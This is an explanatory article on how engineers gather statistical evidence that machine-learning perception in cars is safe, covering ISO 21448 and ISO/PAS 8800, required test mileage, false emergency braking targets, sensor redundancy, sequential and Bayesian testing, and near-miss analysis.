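# Generating evidence efficiently for machine-learning safety in driving: sampling, simulation and field monitoring

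## What must be shown about a car's perception, and what plain road testing costs

A driving system's learned perception uses neural networks to turn data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of where the lanes run, what objects are nearby and how they move. Engineers train such a network on many images in which people have marked the pedestrians, rather than programming it with rules for recognizing them, and it then has to find pedestrians in unmarked images. Self-driving cars depend on learned perception, and so do many cars with human drivers, because an automatic emergency brake has to recognize an obstacle before it can brake for it.

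Anyone who wants to put such a car on the road has to show that it is safe enough, usually with a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. Evidence here means any test result, measurement or record that bears on how often the system will do harm. The most direct way to gather it is to drive the car in real traffic and count what goes wrong. But the worst events are rare, so a drive without any of them is weak evidence unless it is very long. Engineers can calculate the necessary length with fairly simple statistics, and it is long enough that they look for more efficient ways to gather evidence.

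### One pedestrian, from image to brake

Suppose a car is traveling at 50 kilometers per hour and a pedestrian steps into its lane 30 meters ahead. The camera takes perhaps twenty images a second, each a grid of colored pixels. A neural network converts each image into a list of boxes, each with a label such as "pedestrian" and a score between 0 and 1. Software then discards the boxes that score below a threshold and links the rest from image to image, so that the pedestrian becomes a single track with a position and a speed. Radar or lidar may confirm the distance. Another program projects the paths of the car and the pedestrian a few seconds ahead, predicts a collision, and triggers the brakes.

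At this speed the car covers about 14 meters per second, and under hard braking it needs about 12 meters to stop. It therefore has to decide to brake within the first 18 meters, which it covers in 1.3 seconds while the camera takes about 26 images. Missing the pedestrian in one of those images does no harm if the network finds her in the others, but if it misses her in all 26, the car hits her. Misses in successive images are correlated, because whatever hid the pedestrian in one image, such as a dark coat against a dark hedge, is usually still there a twentieth of a second later. So the error rate per image, though comparatively easy to measure, is not enough to determine how often the car will hit somebody.

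The opposite error, a false detection, is also dangerous. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (International Organization for Standardization, 2022), gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign on a highway for a vehicle in front and brakes. The driver behind has no reason to expect this and may run into the car. Engineers could reduce misses by lowering the score threshold, but the car would then brake more often for signs and shadows, and no setting removes both errors.

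Braking too late and braking for no reason are both hazardous behavior, meaning vehicle actions that can lead to harm. ISO calls the circumstance that sets off the behavior (for example, a sign seen at a certain angle on a certain highway) a triggering condition. It calls the weakness this exposes in the system a functional insufficiency. The car can brake wrongly in either way even though the camera works and the program runs as written.

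### The parts of a safety target

The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions in which the system is designed to work, such as types of road, speeds, weather and light. A scenario is a description of a short stretch of traffic, including its road, participants and conditions, that testers can use as a test case. The pedestrian above is one example. The operational profile is how often each situation occurs in use, which the ODD does not specify. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) adopts this term from software testing.

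In a statistical test, the acceptance criterion is the highest rate of harm that people judge tolerable. Someone has to choose that rate, because it cannot be derived from statistics. For an emergency brake, an annex of ISO 21448 requires that false braking be no more frequent than the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk for assisted and automated driving*, read this as a demand for a positive risk balance, meaning that a device meant to prevent rear-end collisions should not cause more of them than it could prevent. They also call the requirement conservative, since not every false braking ends in a collision. One way to use that fact is to split the target into parts that can be measured separately.

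The validation target provides the test that a criterion of this kind lacks. It is the result that will count as showing that the system meets the criterion, such as a certain distance driven without any hazardous behavior.

Finally, the confidence level is one minus the chance that a system worse than the criterion would still pass the test. At 95% confidence, a system that is slightly too dangerous has about a one in twenty chance of passing by luck. The confidence level describes the test, not the probability that a given car is safe. If a company submitted only unsafe systems, every one that passed would be unsafe, whatever the confidence level.

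### How far to drive without a failure

Let A be the accepted rate, in events per mile, and d the distance of the test. If events occur independently of one another and at a constant rate, their number over the distance follows the Poisson distribution. For a system whose rate is exactly A, the expected number of events is A × d, and the probability of seeing exactly i of them is

e^(−A·d) · (A·d)^i / i!

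For i = 0 this reduces to e^(−A·d). That is the chance that a system right at the limit completes the whole drive without an event, and for any system worse than the limit the chance is smaller. Now let α be the largest chance of a wrong pass that one is willing to tolerate. Setting e^(−A·d) equal to α and taking logarithms gives the failure-free distance:

**d = −ln(α) / A**

Betschinske and colleagues derive this form of the formula from ISO 21448. They warn that the standard uses α for the confidence level, which is 1 − α here.

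At 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the required distance is about three divided by the accepted rate. Showing a rate of at most one event per million miles takes about three million miles of driving without an event.

For deaths the accepted rate is much lower. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organization RAND, started from the 32,719 people who died on American roads in 2013, which comes to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Put into the formula:

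d = 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

They imagined a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night all year at an average of 25 miles per hour. Such a fleet would need about 12.5 years. (Their own derivation treats every mile as a separate trial with a binomial distribution. At rates this low the two methods differ by less than two miles in the 275 million.)

The required mileage depends heavily on the confidence level. At 50%, which Kalra and Paddock note the car industry sometimes uses for vehicle components, the formula gives about 64 million miles, compared with about 420 million at 99%.

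All of this assumes that no one dies during the drive. For the same 95% confidence, a test plan that allows one death needs about 435 million miles, and one that allows two needs about 578 million. A test that allows no deaths is the shortest, but cars safer than the criterion often fail it. A car with half the accepted death rate would have only a 22% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. Even a car ten times safer than the criterion would fail about one time in four.

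Kalra and Paddock also asked two harder questions, and answered all three for injuries and crashes as well. The times in brackets are for the same fleet of 100 cars.

| What the test should show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than this, with no event in the test, at 95% confidence | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
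| The rate itself, to within 20%, at 95% confidence | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| A rate 20% below that of human drivers, at 95% confidence and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The table shows that a few million miles of road testing can support a claim about injuries or crashes, provided the car has none. No plausible test fleet could drive enough miles before release to support a claim about deaths. Fleets already in public service, such as Waymo's driverless taxis, gather miles on a large scale, but too late to inform the decision to release the cars.

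The human benchmark also varies with the year and the vehicles counted. The American death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, so a car that matched human drivers that year would have fallen well short by 2013. The 2013 rate of 1.09 includes motorcycles, whose riders die at about twenty times the overall rate. Excluding motorcycles lowers the benchmark rate and so increases the required test distance. Kalra and Paddock describe their results as optimistic because they treated the benchmark as exactly known.

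### What the formula takes for granted

The arithmetic is short because the assumptions do much of the work.

One assumption is that the failure rate is constant. Real driving mixes easy miles with hard ones, so an average is good enough only if the test routes are representative, with the same mixture as later use. Suppose that 2% of all miles are in conditions where the system fails a hundred times as often as elsewhere, and that the test drivers avoid those conditions. The true average rate is then about three times the measured rate, and more driving on the same routes will not reveal the difference. Zhao and colleagues describe road miles as, in effect, a random draw of scenarios from the operational profile, and note that the statistics hold only for that profile.

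Independence means that one event does not make another more or less likely, and the Poisson distribution also requires that no two events happen at once. Deaths violate these assumptions slightly, because one crash can kill several people. Counting fatal crashes instead would avoid this problem, but the required distance would be somewhat longer because there are fewer fatal crashes than deaths. Learned perception may violate independence more seriously, because the cars in a fleet run the same network. If one car fails at a particular junction in low sun, the others may well fail there too.

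The last assumption is that the system stays the same. A failure-free test fails as soon as hazardous behavior occurs. The engineers must then begin a new test, and they may have to change the system first, depending on how severe the behavior was. They may not keep driving until the average looks acceptable, because that would give a bad system several chances to pass, and Betschinske and colleagues point out that the chance of a wrong pass would then rise above α. Strictly speaking, any other change to the system also requires a new test, because the miles are evidence only about the version that drove them. A developer with the RAND fleet would therefore have to leave the software unchanged for twelve and a half years.

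Simple models of road testing assume that failures occur independently and at a constant rate. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that software updates and changing surroundings violate both assumptions, but still regard the models as a useful approximation. That seems fair for estimating the order of magnitude, but the approximation is less reassuring when a safety case rests on a test distance that only just meets the target.

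### Why learning makes it harder

The problem of rare events is much older than neural networks and would exist even for a car with hand-written software, but machine learning adds further difficulties.

A perception network has no complete specification, because nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. Testers can check a conventional component line by line against a written description of what it should do for each input. For the network, training images take the place of that description, but they do not settle what it should do with a person in a carnival costume or one carrying a sheet of plywood. Testers can confirm that the network is right about the images they have, but they cannot infer from its code that it will be right about others.

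Developers add training images for the weak spots they know about, so the remaining errors tend to cluster in conditions nobody foresaw. A network may perform very well on average and still fail on nearly every image of some unusual kind. If a large test set contains few such images, these failures barely change the average, and a short road test may not include the condition at all.

Labeling adds to the cost of road testing. A network misses objects far more often than the car crashes, so counting misses would be an attractive way to learn more from each mile, but misses are harder to detect. When a network overlooks a pedestrian who stays on the sidewalk, its output contains no trace of her, and someone has to go through the recording and mark where she was before the miss can be counted. People, or a better set of sensors, must do this for a great many images.

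Finally, retraining weakens evidence that the developer already has. In conventional software, an engineer can often show that a repair affects only one function. But retraining changes many of a network's internal numbers together, so a new version that handles the carnival costume may do worse on something the old version handled well. Earlier results still have some value as evidence, since the versions are usually similar, but the failure-free distance does not show how much.

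### ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800

ISO 26262, the older safety standard for car electronics, deals with malfunctions, such as a short circuit or a programming error, and is based on the assumption that a system which works as intended is safe. A perception network can cause a crash without malfunctioning, and ISO 21448 covers such cases. ISO describes the newer standard's subject as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. It names the inability to perceive the environment correctly as one cause of hazardous behavior, and adds that such causes are particularly relevant where a system uses machine learning. The standard covers emergency braking and every level of driving automation.

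Under the standard, a developer specifies the function, identifies the hazardous behavior that could result, and sets acceptance criteria. The developer next searches for triggering conditions and changes the design where they matter, and only then plans the testing. After release, the developer has to keep monitoring the system in the field, partly to check whether the earlier risk estimate was right.

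For testing, the important distinction is between known and unknown hazardous scenarios. The developer has identified the known ones as possible sources of harm, and testers can stage them on a track or in simulation as often as necessary. An example is a child running out between parked cars. The standard also requires the developer to show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios, which no one has identified, is acceptable. The methods it recommends for this include exploring real traffic and long-term fleet tests. Random road miles are valuable here because they can reveal such scenarios.

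Zhao and colleagues explain why lengthening the list of known scenarios is not enough to deal with the unknown. A tester may cover every item on the list and still not know the probability of a crash in the next randomly chosen scenario, because coverage doesn't measure how often each situation arises in use. Such testing may also find bugs that rarely cause failures. The paper cites an old study of large IBM software systems, in which over 60% of the faults would each have caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing many faults of that kind improves safety less than fixing one that appears every five years. Even so, in the paper's models, road testing is better in some circumstances and scenario testing in others.

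ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both earlier standards to machine learning. (A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a lighter kind of ISO document.) It treats the data set as having its own safety life cycle, from requirements and design to verification and maintenance. It also covers collecting field data, validating a network again after retraining, and the special problems of testing learned components. It does not state how much evidence is enough. Its introduction explains that AI applications in cars are too varied, and the technology changes too quickly, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. The document concentrates instead on how to build an argument for each project. ISO is already revising it and in October 2026 was preparing *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, the first part of a planned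 series.

The standards therefore specify what a developer should argue for but leave the amount of testing largely open, and practice is correspondingly loose. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft of another ISO document, which suggests that a car that drives itself while a person stands ready to take over could need only about as much road testing as today's assistance systems, where the driver watches the road throughout. They write that deriving the test distance for the more automated car in the same way as for assistance systems would give an infeasible result.

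Their own article, from a project funded by the automotive supplier Continental, reviews ten ways of reducing the mileage. They judge, subjectively by their own account, that all ten have gaps or other substantial shortcomings and that none can replace road testing altogether. Methods that replace part of it can still be useful. A developer can test likely failures more often than they occur on the road, simulate the drive, choose images carefully, or watch the system after release. Each method reduces the miles needed by relying on an assumption, for instance that the simulator resembles the road or that last year's data still describe this year's car. An assessment of any such method should therefore cover both how many miles it saves and what it assumes.

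## False emergency braking: splitting one safety target into parts that can be measured

The emergency-brake example in the annex of ISO 21448 concerns false braking, which can throw the car's passengers forward or cause a rear-end collision. Betschinske and colleagues rebuilt the example as a chain of calculations, from traffic statistics to a test distance, to find where each proposal for reducing that distance would apply. In its basic form, the chain compares the rate of false braking directly with a tolerable rate of collisions, which results in a very long test drive. Several of the proposals shorten the drive by splitting this comparison into quantities that are easier to measure.

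### A benchmark from human drivers

The average distance between rear-end collisions is the distance that all vehicles in a country travel in a year, divided by the number of rear-end collisions in that year. The emergency brake must not brake falsely more than once per that distance. The annex recommends a high estimate of the distance travelled and a low estimate of the number of collisions. These estimates treat human drivers as being as safe as the data allow, which makes the criterion strict.

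Engineers can tighten the criterion with a safety factor above one. Another factor allows for collisions in which the driver in front had a good reason to brake, since these are a poor benchmark for unjustified braking. Its size has to be estimated, for example by simulation. Betschinske and colleagues also suggest correcting the benchmark because it is too lenient. An emergency brake prevents only some of the rear-end collisions that humans cause, so a device that caused as many as humans do would do more harm than good.

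Suppose all this leads to an accepted rate of one harmful collision per 10 million kilometers, or 10⁻⁷ per kilometer. (The numbers in this braking example are invented.) By the failure-free formula, the car would have to drive about 30 million kilometers without any false braking to pass at 95% confidence.

### Working back from harm to braking

False braking does harm only if another vehicle is close behind, its driver fails to stop or swerve in time, and the impact is hard enough to count. The annex gives each step a probability, using the categories of exposure, controllability and severity from the older standard ISO 26262. Each probability is conditional on the step before it. Multiplying them by the rate of false braking gives the rate of harm, so the accepted rate of braking is

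**accepted braking rate = accepted harm rate / [P(exposure) × P(not controllable) × P(severe)]**

Suppose a vehicle is close behind in 20% of false brakings, its driver fails to react in time in 10% of those cases, and half of the resulting collisions are severe enough to count as harm. Then 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.01, or 1%, of false brakings cause harm. The accepted false-braking rate is therefore 10⁻⁵ per kilometer, a hundred times the accepted harm rate, and the test distance falls from about 30 million kilometers to about 300,000.

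The car has not changed, so the whole saving comes from knowledge about traffic, and any error in that knowledge affects the result. If a vehicle is actually close behind in 40% of cases, a car that brakes falsely at the accepted rate causes twice the accepted harm. Betschinske and colleagues note that the annex's confidence level does not account for uncertainty in the three probabilities. They think this may be acceptable because many established benchmarks also lack confidence bounds, but they would prefer to include the uncertainty.

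In *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) raise a more basic objection to the annex: each probability should depend on all the earlier steps, not only the one just before it. (SOTIF is the standard's abbreviation for safety of the intended functionality.) For example, if signs on highways cause most of a car's false emergency braking, the vehicles behind it will be traveling fast, so a severity figure averaged over all rear-end collisions, including those in city queues, will be too low.

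Putze and colleagues also point out that several hazardous behaviors can lead to the same harm. A car might cause rear-end collisions both by braking for nothing and by braking harder than necessary for something real. The contributions add up, so each behavior can account for only part of the accepted rate. The annex leaves this out without mentioning the simplification.

Finally, the annex treats the probabilities as known from field data and the same for every car. But a self-driving car influences its own exposure. In one example, the danger is ice falling from the roof of a truck, and a car whose software prefers highways will spend more time behind trucks. This objection is weaker for an emergency brake in a car with a human driver, who chooses the route and the speed.

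Their remedy is to list every known combination of triggering condition, hazardous behavior and hazardous event, to multiply the probabilities along each chain, and to add up the chains:

P(harm) ≤ Σ P(trigger) × P(behavior | trigger) × P(event | behavior, trigger) × P(harm | event, behavior, trigger)

The sum is an upper limit because the same harm may appear in more than one chain. It is easier to defend than the annex's single product, but much less convenient. Every probability needs its own evidence for the system in question, or at least a reason why it doesn't, and the limit holds only if the list includes every combination that can cause harm.

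### Working back from braking to its trigger

The braking rate itself is still a single number that takes a long drive to measure. A method for splitting a rate of this kind comes from Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, and ISO 21448 has adopted it in another part of the same annex. Their example concerns missed objects. A car drives at constant speed along a straight single-lane road on which stationary objects sometimes lie, and it can hit one only if there is one to hit. So

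collisions per kilometer = objects per kilometer × probability of missing an object

The two factors can come from different sources. Road statistics may show that there is fewer than one object per 100 kilometers, and separate tests of the perception system may show that it misses fewer than one object in 1,000. Together these give less than one collision per 100,000 kilometers.

If the estimate for the objects has at most an α₁ chance of being wrong and the estimate for the misses has at most an α₂ chance, then the chance that at least one is wrong is at most α₁ + α₂, whether or not the errors are independent. The confidence in the product is therefore at least 1 − (α₁ + α₂). For example, two estimates at 95% confidence support a combined claim at 90%, or at 90.25% if their data are independent.

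In a larger calculation in the same paper, the target is one collision per million kilometers at 90% confidence, split into one object per 1,000 kilometers and one miss per 1,000 objects. If the true rates are half these limits, about 15,900 approaches to an object and 26,500 kilometers of observed road give each test an 80% chance of success. A direct test at the same confidence would take 2.3 million kilometers without a collision.

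However, on that road the car would meet an object only once in 2,000 kilometers, so meeting 15,900 in ordinary driving would take about 32 million kilometers. The split saves distance only if testers can place objects in front of the car or already have recordings of them. Vaicenavicius and colleagues expect the perception data to come from designed experiments, so the test objects have to be a fair sample of what lies on real roads. If the testers use cardboard boxes and the road has dark truck tires, the product of the two numbers is wrong even though both measurements are correct.

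Since nobody knows how strongly misses in successive images are related, the paper assumes the worst case, in which a car that misses the object in its most reliable image misses it in all the others too. The chance of missing the object altogether is then no larger than the chance of missing it in that one image. To argue that a system is unsafe, the paper instead assumes that misses are independent and shows that the car would still hit too many objects.

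False braking does no harm in this simplified example. Vaicenavicius and colleagues suggest treating it the same way, with limits on how often a known triggering condition occurs and how often the car brakes falsely under that condition. They admit that this does not work when rare combinations of conditions, a "perfect storm", cause hazardous behavior in a system whose workings are not transparent. They see no alternative to brute-force testing for this behavior in such systems, which include neural networks.

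Betschinske and colleagues describe a version for emergency brakes that doesn't need a list of road conditions, which several of them had proposed in 2024. It uses an event inside the car's software. Before braking, the software has to predict a collision, and sometimes it predicts one that is not going to happen. Most of these false collision predictions have no effect, because the decision logic requires more before it brakes. The accepted rate of false predictions is therefore higher than the accepted rate of false braking:

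accepted rate of false predictions = accepted rate of false braking / P(braking | false prediction)

To be safe, the engineers divide the accepted braking rate by the upper confidence limit of the probability that a false prediction leads to braking. With an accepted rate of 10⁻⁵ per kilometer and an upper limit of 1 in 100, the car may make one false prediction per 1,000 kilometers. Showing this at 97.5% confidence takes about 3,700 kilometers without a false prediction, compared with 300,000 for the direct test.

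But establishing the figure of one in 100 at 97.5% confidence takes about 370 false predictions, none of which leads to braking. A car that makes one false prediction per 1,000 kilometers would need 370,000 kilometers to produce them, which is more than the direct test would have taken. In simulations by the Darmstadt group, estimating the probability that a false prediction leads to braking from road data still required extra samples. The group proposes replaying recordings from earlier car models through the current software. This works if the old recordings produce the same mixture of false predictions as the new car makes on the road, but the group has not yet found a way to prove that they do.

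### Two sensing systems in one car

Another way to split the target is to give the car two complete sensing systems, so that the car fails only when both systems fail at once. ISO 21448 then permits lower targets for each system. The best-known argument of this kind comes from Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver assistance and self-driving technology.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, put the death rate of human driving at about 10⁻⁶ per hour and assumed that society would want machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour by driving would take on the order of 10⁹ hours, or thirty billion miles. They claimed that about 10⁵ hours of recorded data would be enough for the sensing system, partly because at least two independent subsystems would detect every object. Multiplying the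 failure rates of two such subsystems gives a figure of this size. If each fails once in 32,000 hours, both fail together at about 10⁻⁹ per hour, and showing at 95% confidence that one of them meets its rate takes about 95,000 hours of testing without a failure.

Mobileye later built one development car that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone. A production car would combine the two systems. On its web page *True Redundancy*, the company estimates that each subsystem needs tens of thousands of hours of validation data, while a car that merges its sensor data before building a picture of the road needs hundreds of millions. An earlier company post, *AV safety demands true redundancy* (2020), gave the larger figure as millions of hours.

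Suppose each subsystem has a probability of 10⁻⁴ of failing in any hour. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸. This is pessimistic in one way, since it counts two failures forty minutes apart as a joint failure. Now suppose 1% of the camera system's failures happen together with a failure of the radar and lidar system, perhaps because heavy snow affects both. The joint probability is then 10⁻⁴ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶, a hundred times higher. To keep it at 10⁻⁸, no more than one in 10,000 of the camera system's failures can coincide with a failure of the radar and lidar system.

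To show independence from data at 95% confidence, a developer would need about 30,000 failures of one subsystem, none of them shared by the other. At one failure per 10,000 hours, that means 300 million hours of driving. Testing the combined system directly against a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour also takes 300 million hours. Gathering statistical evidence for independence from ordinary driving therefore takes as many hours as the test it is supposed to replace, and a developer who wants to drive fewer hours has to argue for independence on other grounds.

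The best of these reasons are physical. A camera depends on the light in the scene, while lidar supplies its own and radar uses radio waves, so darkness or low sun can blind the camera without affecting the other two. Vaicenavicius and colleagues expect disturbances in the two kinds of sensor to be at most weakly related after accounting for the weather and the arrangement of objects in the scene. But weather and unusual arrangements are among the most likely causes of sensors failing together. For example, a pedestrian almost hidden behind a parked van is hard for every sensor to detect.

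Besides physical causes, shared training may make both networks fail together. They may have learned from recordings of the same roads, with labels from the same people and the same list of object types. If nobody labeled overturned trailers, both networks may fail to recognize one. Separate sensors do not remove this gap, but separate training data and different methods can reduce it. Mobileye varies the methods, for example by detecting vehicles both from their appearance in a single image and by triangulation between several cameras.

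The company's own statements depend on the same condition. Its description of its safety methodology says that separate sensors increase the "independence", in quotation marks, and then gives the chance of missing an object as the product of the two individual chances. The description reports no measured rate of joint failures. A theorem in a Mobileye presentation explicitly assumes independence. If three subsystems each fail with a probability of at most ε and their failures are independent, the combination fails with a probability on the order of ε². The theorem is about how to combine the outputs and is not evidence that any real subsystems fail independently.

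Developers don't have to assume full independence. Betschinske and colleagues cite work by Berk and others that replaces the ordinary binomial distribution with a beta-binomial distribution, which allows for related sensor errors. A developer could also check how the radar and lidar system performed at moments when the camera system failed. A few hundred such failures would be too few to support the claim of one in 10,000, but they would reveal an overlap of several percent if one existed, and that would rule out multiplying the two rates.

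The way a car combines its sensors also affects both kinds of emergency-braking error. Driving Vision News noted in *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond"* (2025) that false braking becomes three times as likely if the car brakes whenever any one of three sensors signals a need to. If all three must agree, false braking becomes rarer, but any one sensor can prevent a necessary stop. Betschinske and colleagues add that a second, fully independent channel for an emergency brake is typically neither affordable nor desirable. They see redundancy as an argument that applies to parts of the system.

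### Stopping when the evidence is clear

The remaining savings come from the statistics and the choice of roads. A single false braking ends a failure-free test, even after 290,000 of 300,000 kilometers. Sequential testing, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, lets engineers check the results continuously. They choose two false-braking rates, one for a barely acceptable system and one for a clearly better system. As the car drives, they calculate how many times more probable the observed events are under the better rate than under the barely acceptable one. They accept the system if this ratio is high enough, reject it if the ratio is low enough, and otherwise keep driving.

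In one example, the accepted rate is one false braking per 100,000 kilometers and a better rate is one per 200,000. The engineers want at most a 5% chance of accepting a barely acceptable system and at most a 20% chance of rejecting the better one. A car with no false braking then passes after about 555,000 kilometers, and each false braking adds about 139,000. A car at the better rate needs around 1.2 million kilometers on average, while a fixed-length test with the same error rates would take about 1.9 million.

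The shortest possible drive therefore becomes longer, but a good car no longer fails because of one unlucky event. Betschinske and colleagues calculate that, at 99% confidence, Wald's method could bring the shortest drive below the failure-free distance only if the engineers accepted a more than 92% chance of rejecting a system that meets the better rate.

The method also requires both rates to be at least as strict as the acceptance criterion. Betschinske and colleagues found a published proposal for driver assistance systems that sets one of them less strictly than the criterion. This shortens the drives, but the test no longer limits the chance that an unacceptable system passes. The required distance also grows without limit as the two rates get closer together.

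### Starting from what is already known

Engineers can also reduce test driving with Bayesian statistics. They start with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what they believe about the failure rate before the test, and update it with the results. If they already have good reason to think the car is safe, they need fewer kilometers to become confident of it.

The choice of prior can shorten the required test drive even when engineers know nothing about the failure rate. With a flat prior, which treats all failure rates alike, a failure-free drive has to be exactly as long as the formula in ISO 21448 requires. That formula comes from a Bayesian paper. Jeffreys' prior, another common choice, is also called uninformative but puts more weight on rates near zero. It reduces the distance required at 95% confidence from 300,000 to about 192,000 kilometers, though no test or experience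 justifies the reduction. Betschinske and colleagues therefore recommend a flat prior until there is an accepted method for turning expert knowledge or data from earlier models into a prior. They also warn that a small software change can shift a system's behavior considerably, so earlier models may be a poor guide.

Conservative Bayesian inference is meant to let an assessor use prior knowledge without inventing a complete prior distribution. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and Flynn, 2019) applies a version of it to self-driving cars. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, for instance "I am 90% sure that the car brakes falsely less than once per million kilometers". Many distributions fit such a statement, and the method uses the least favorable one. For a drive without failures, that distribution puts the 90% probability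 at one false braking per million kilometers and the remaining 10% just above the accepted rate, where a bad system is hardest to tell from a good one.

If the accepted rate is one false braking per 100,000 kilometers, an assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that the system meets it needs about 83,000 kilometers without a false braking to become 95% sure. An assessor who is only 50% sure needs about 327,000, slightly more than the ordinary formula requires, and one who is already 95% sure needs no driving. The evidence behind the initial confidence, such as design analysis or component tests, must therefore replace the kilometers saved, and it is hard to express as a percentage when the component is a neural network.

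Later work has addressed some of the pitfalls. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) shows that naive attempts to be conservative can produce overconfident results. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the approach to tests whose failures may be related, a realistic concern for a fleet of cars with the same network. The software still has to stay fixed during the test, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out.

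### Harder roads and near misses

Testers can also drive where trouble is more likely. ISO 21448 mentions choosing routes by how critical they are and leaving out conditions in which the system is inactive. Betschinske and colleagues describe a German project that scored road sections by the events recorded there and planned test routes with high scores.

Such a route overstates the failure rate, so the results need a correction. Suppose steel bridges make up 1% of ordinary driving and 20% of the test. Each false braking on a bridge should then count as one twentieth of an event, and each one elsewhere as about 1.24 events. This is importance sampling, which researchers use widely in simulation. The car covers as much bridge distance in 100,000 test kilometers as in 2 million kilometers of ordinary driving.

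But only 80,000 of the test kilometers are on other roads. Even without a single false braking there, the test can only show at 95% confidence that the rate on those roads is below one per 27,000 kilometers, a limit well above the accepted one per 100,000. The high-yield route therefore saves distance only if the engineers already know that false braking is rare on other roads. Betschinske and colleagues also worry that the scores may reflect coincidence. If the recorded events happened on bridges because the test drivers crossed them at dusk, driving over more bridges at noon will reveal little. They found no real road tests that combined route planning with a statistical correction. Engineers can safely leave out only those conditions in which the brake certainly can't act.

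Extreme value analysis uses near misses, which are far more common than the event of interest. Hydrologists estimate the height of a flood that comes once in a thousand years from a few decades of measurements, and traffic researchers do something similar with the time to collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would meet if neither changed course. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) gives a typical procedure. The analyst keeps only the cases below some threshold and fits a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard curve for extreme values. The curve then gives the share of cases in which the time would shrink to zero, which means a crash:

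share = (1 + ξ × y / σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here y is the gap between the threshold and a crash, σ describes how widely the near misses spread, and ξ determines how quickly the tail thins out. With a threshold of 1.5 seconds and a σ of 0.3 seconds, a ξ of 0.1 implies that 1.7% of near misses end in a crash. A ξ of −0.1 implies 0.1%, and a ξ of −0.2 implies that crashes are impossible. Analysts estimate ξ from the near misses, often only a few, so a modest error in ξ can greatly change the estimated crash probability.

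Betschinske and colleagues report that Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson used this approach on ordinary driving data and obtained collision rates consistent with traffic statistics, from much less driving than a failure-free test would need. The results depended heavily on how they measured closeness to a crash. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) tested a model of this type on sensor data from Waymo's cars, comparing predicted with observed near misses at six kinds of site. The model predicted too many of the most severe near misses and too few of the milder ones. Overpredicting severe near misses is the safer error, but because the model fits poorly within the observed range, its predictions beyond that range are doubtful.

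To apply the idea to false braking, engineers need a measure of how close the software came to braking without cause. Schrimpf, Betschinske and Peters proposed one in 2024, based on signals from inside the system. The analysis then assumes that a false braking is a more extreme version of the many times the car nearly braked. This is plausible when the radar places a vehicle in the next lane slightly too far to the left. It is less plausible when a network suddenly classifies a shadow as a truck, because the measure may jump straight from a harmless value to one that triggers braking. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues made a related objection to counting how often a safety driver takes over, arguing that the link between "almost an accident" and an accident probably fails in the difficult, rare cases.

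### The ratings

Betschinske and colleagues subjectively rated their ten approaches on four criteria. One approach is to require a lower confidence level. ISO 21448 sets no minimum and uses only 67% in its example, and raising that to 99% makes the required drive more than four times as long. Other approaches include replaying old road data as though a new car had recorded them, and testing with selected scenarios.

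| Approach | Can one calculate the saving? | Is it safe from hidden errors? | Is it ready to use? | Does it work without access to the system's internals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting harm into exposure, control and severity | good | neutral to good | good | good |
| Splitting the hazardous behavior by its trigger | good | neutral to good | neutral to good | poor to good |
| Redundant, independent channels | good | neutral | good | poor |
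| Lower confidence or safety factors | good | poor | good | good |
| Sequential testing | good | neutral | good | good |
| Bayesian statistics | good | poor to good | poor to good | good |
| High-yield routes | poor to good | poor | poor | neutral to good |
| Extreme value analysis | good | poor to good | neutral | poor to good |
| Virtual road testing | good | neutral | poor | poor |
| Scenario-based testing | neutral to good | neutral | neutral | poor to good |

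A "good" in the first column means only that there is a formula for the saving, which may be small or may not exist in practice. Sequential testing is rated "good" although it usually lengthens the shortest possible drive. The split by exposure, control and severity has the best ratings overall, but they hold only if the engineers have checked for the kind of dependencies Putze and colleagues describe. The rating for redundancy seems too high where both channels are learned, because there is so little evidence that they are independent.

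Betschinske and colleagues consider research on splitting the hazardous behavior and on extreme value analysis particularly important, because engineers can also use both to learn how the system behaves shortly before it fails. The Darmstadt group develops both kinds of methods, so it has some stake in this view. Their reason is still a good one, because engineers can't tell from a long drive without false braking how close the car came to it.

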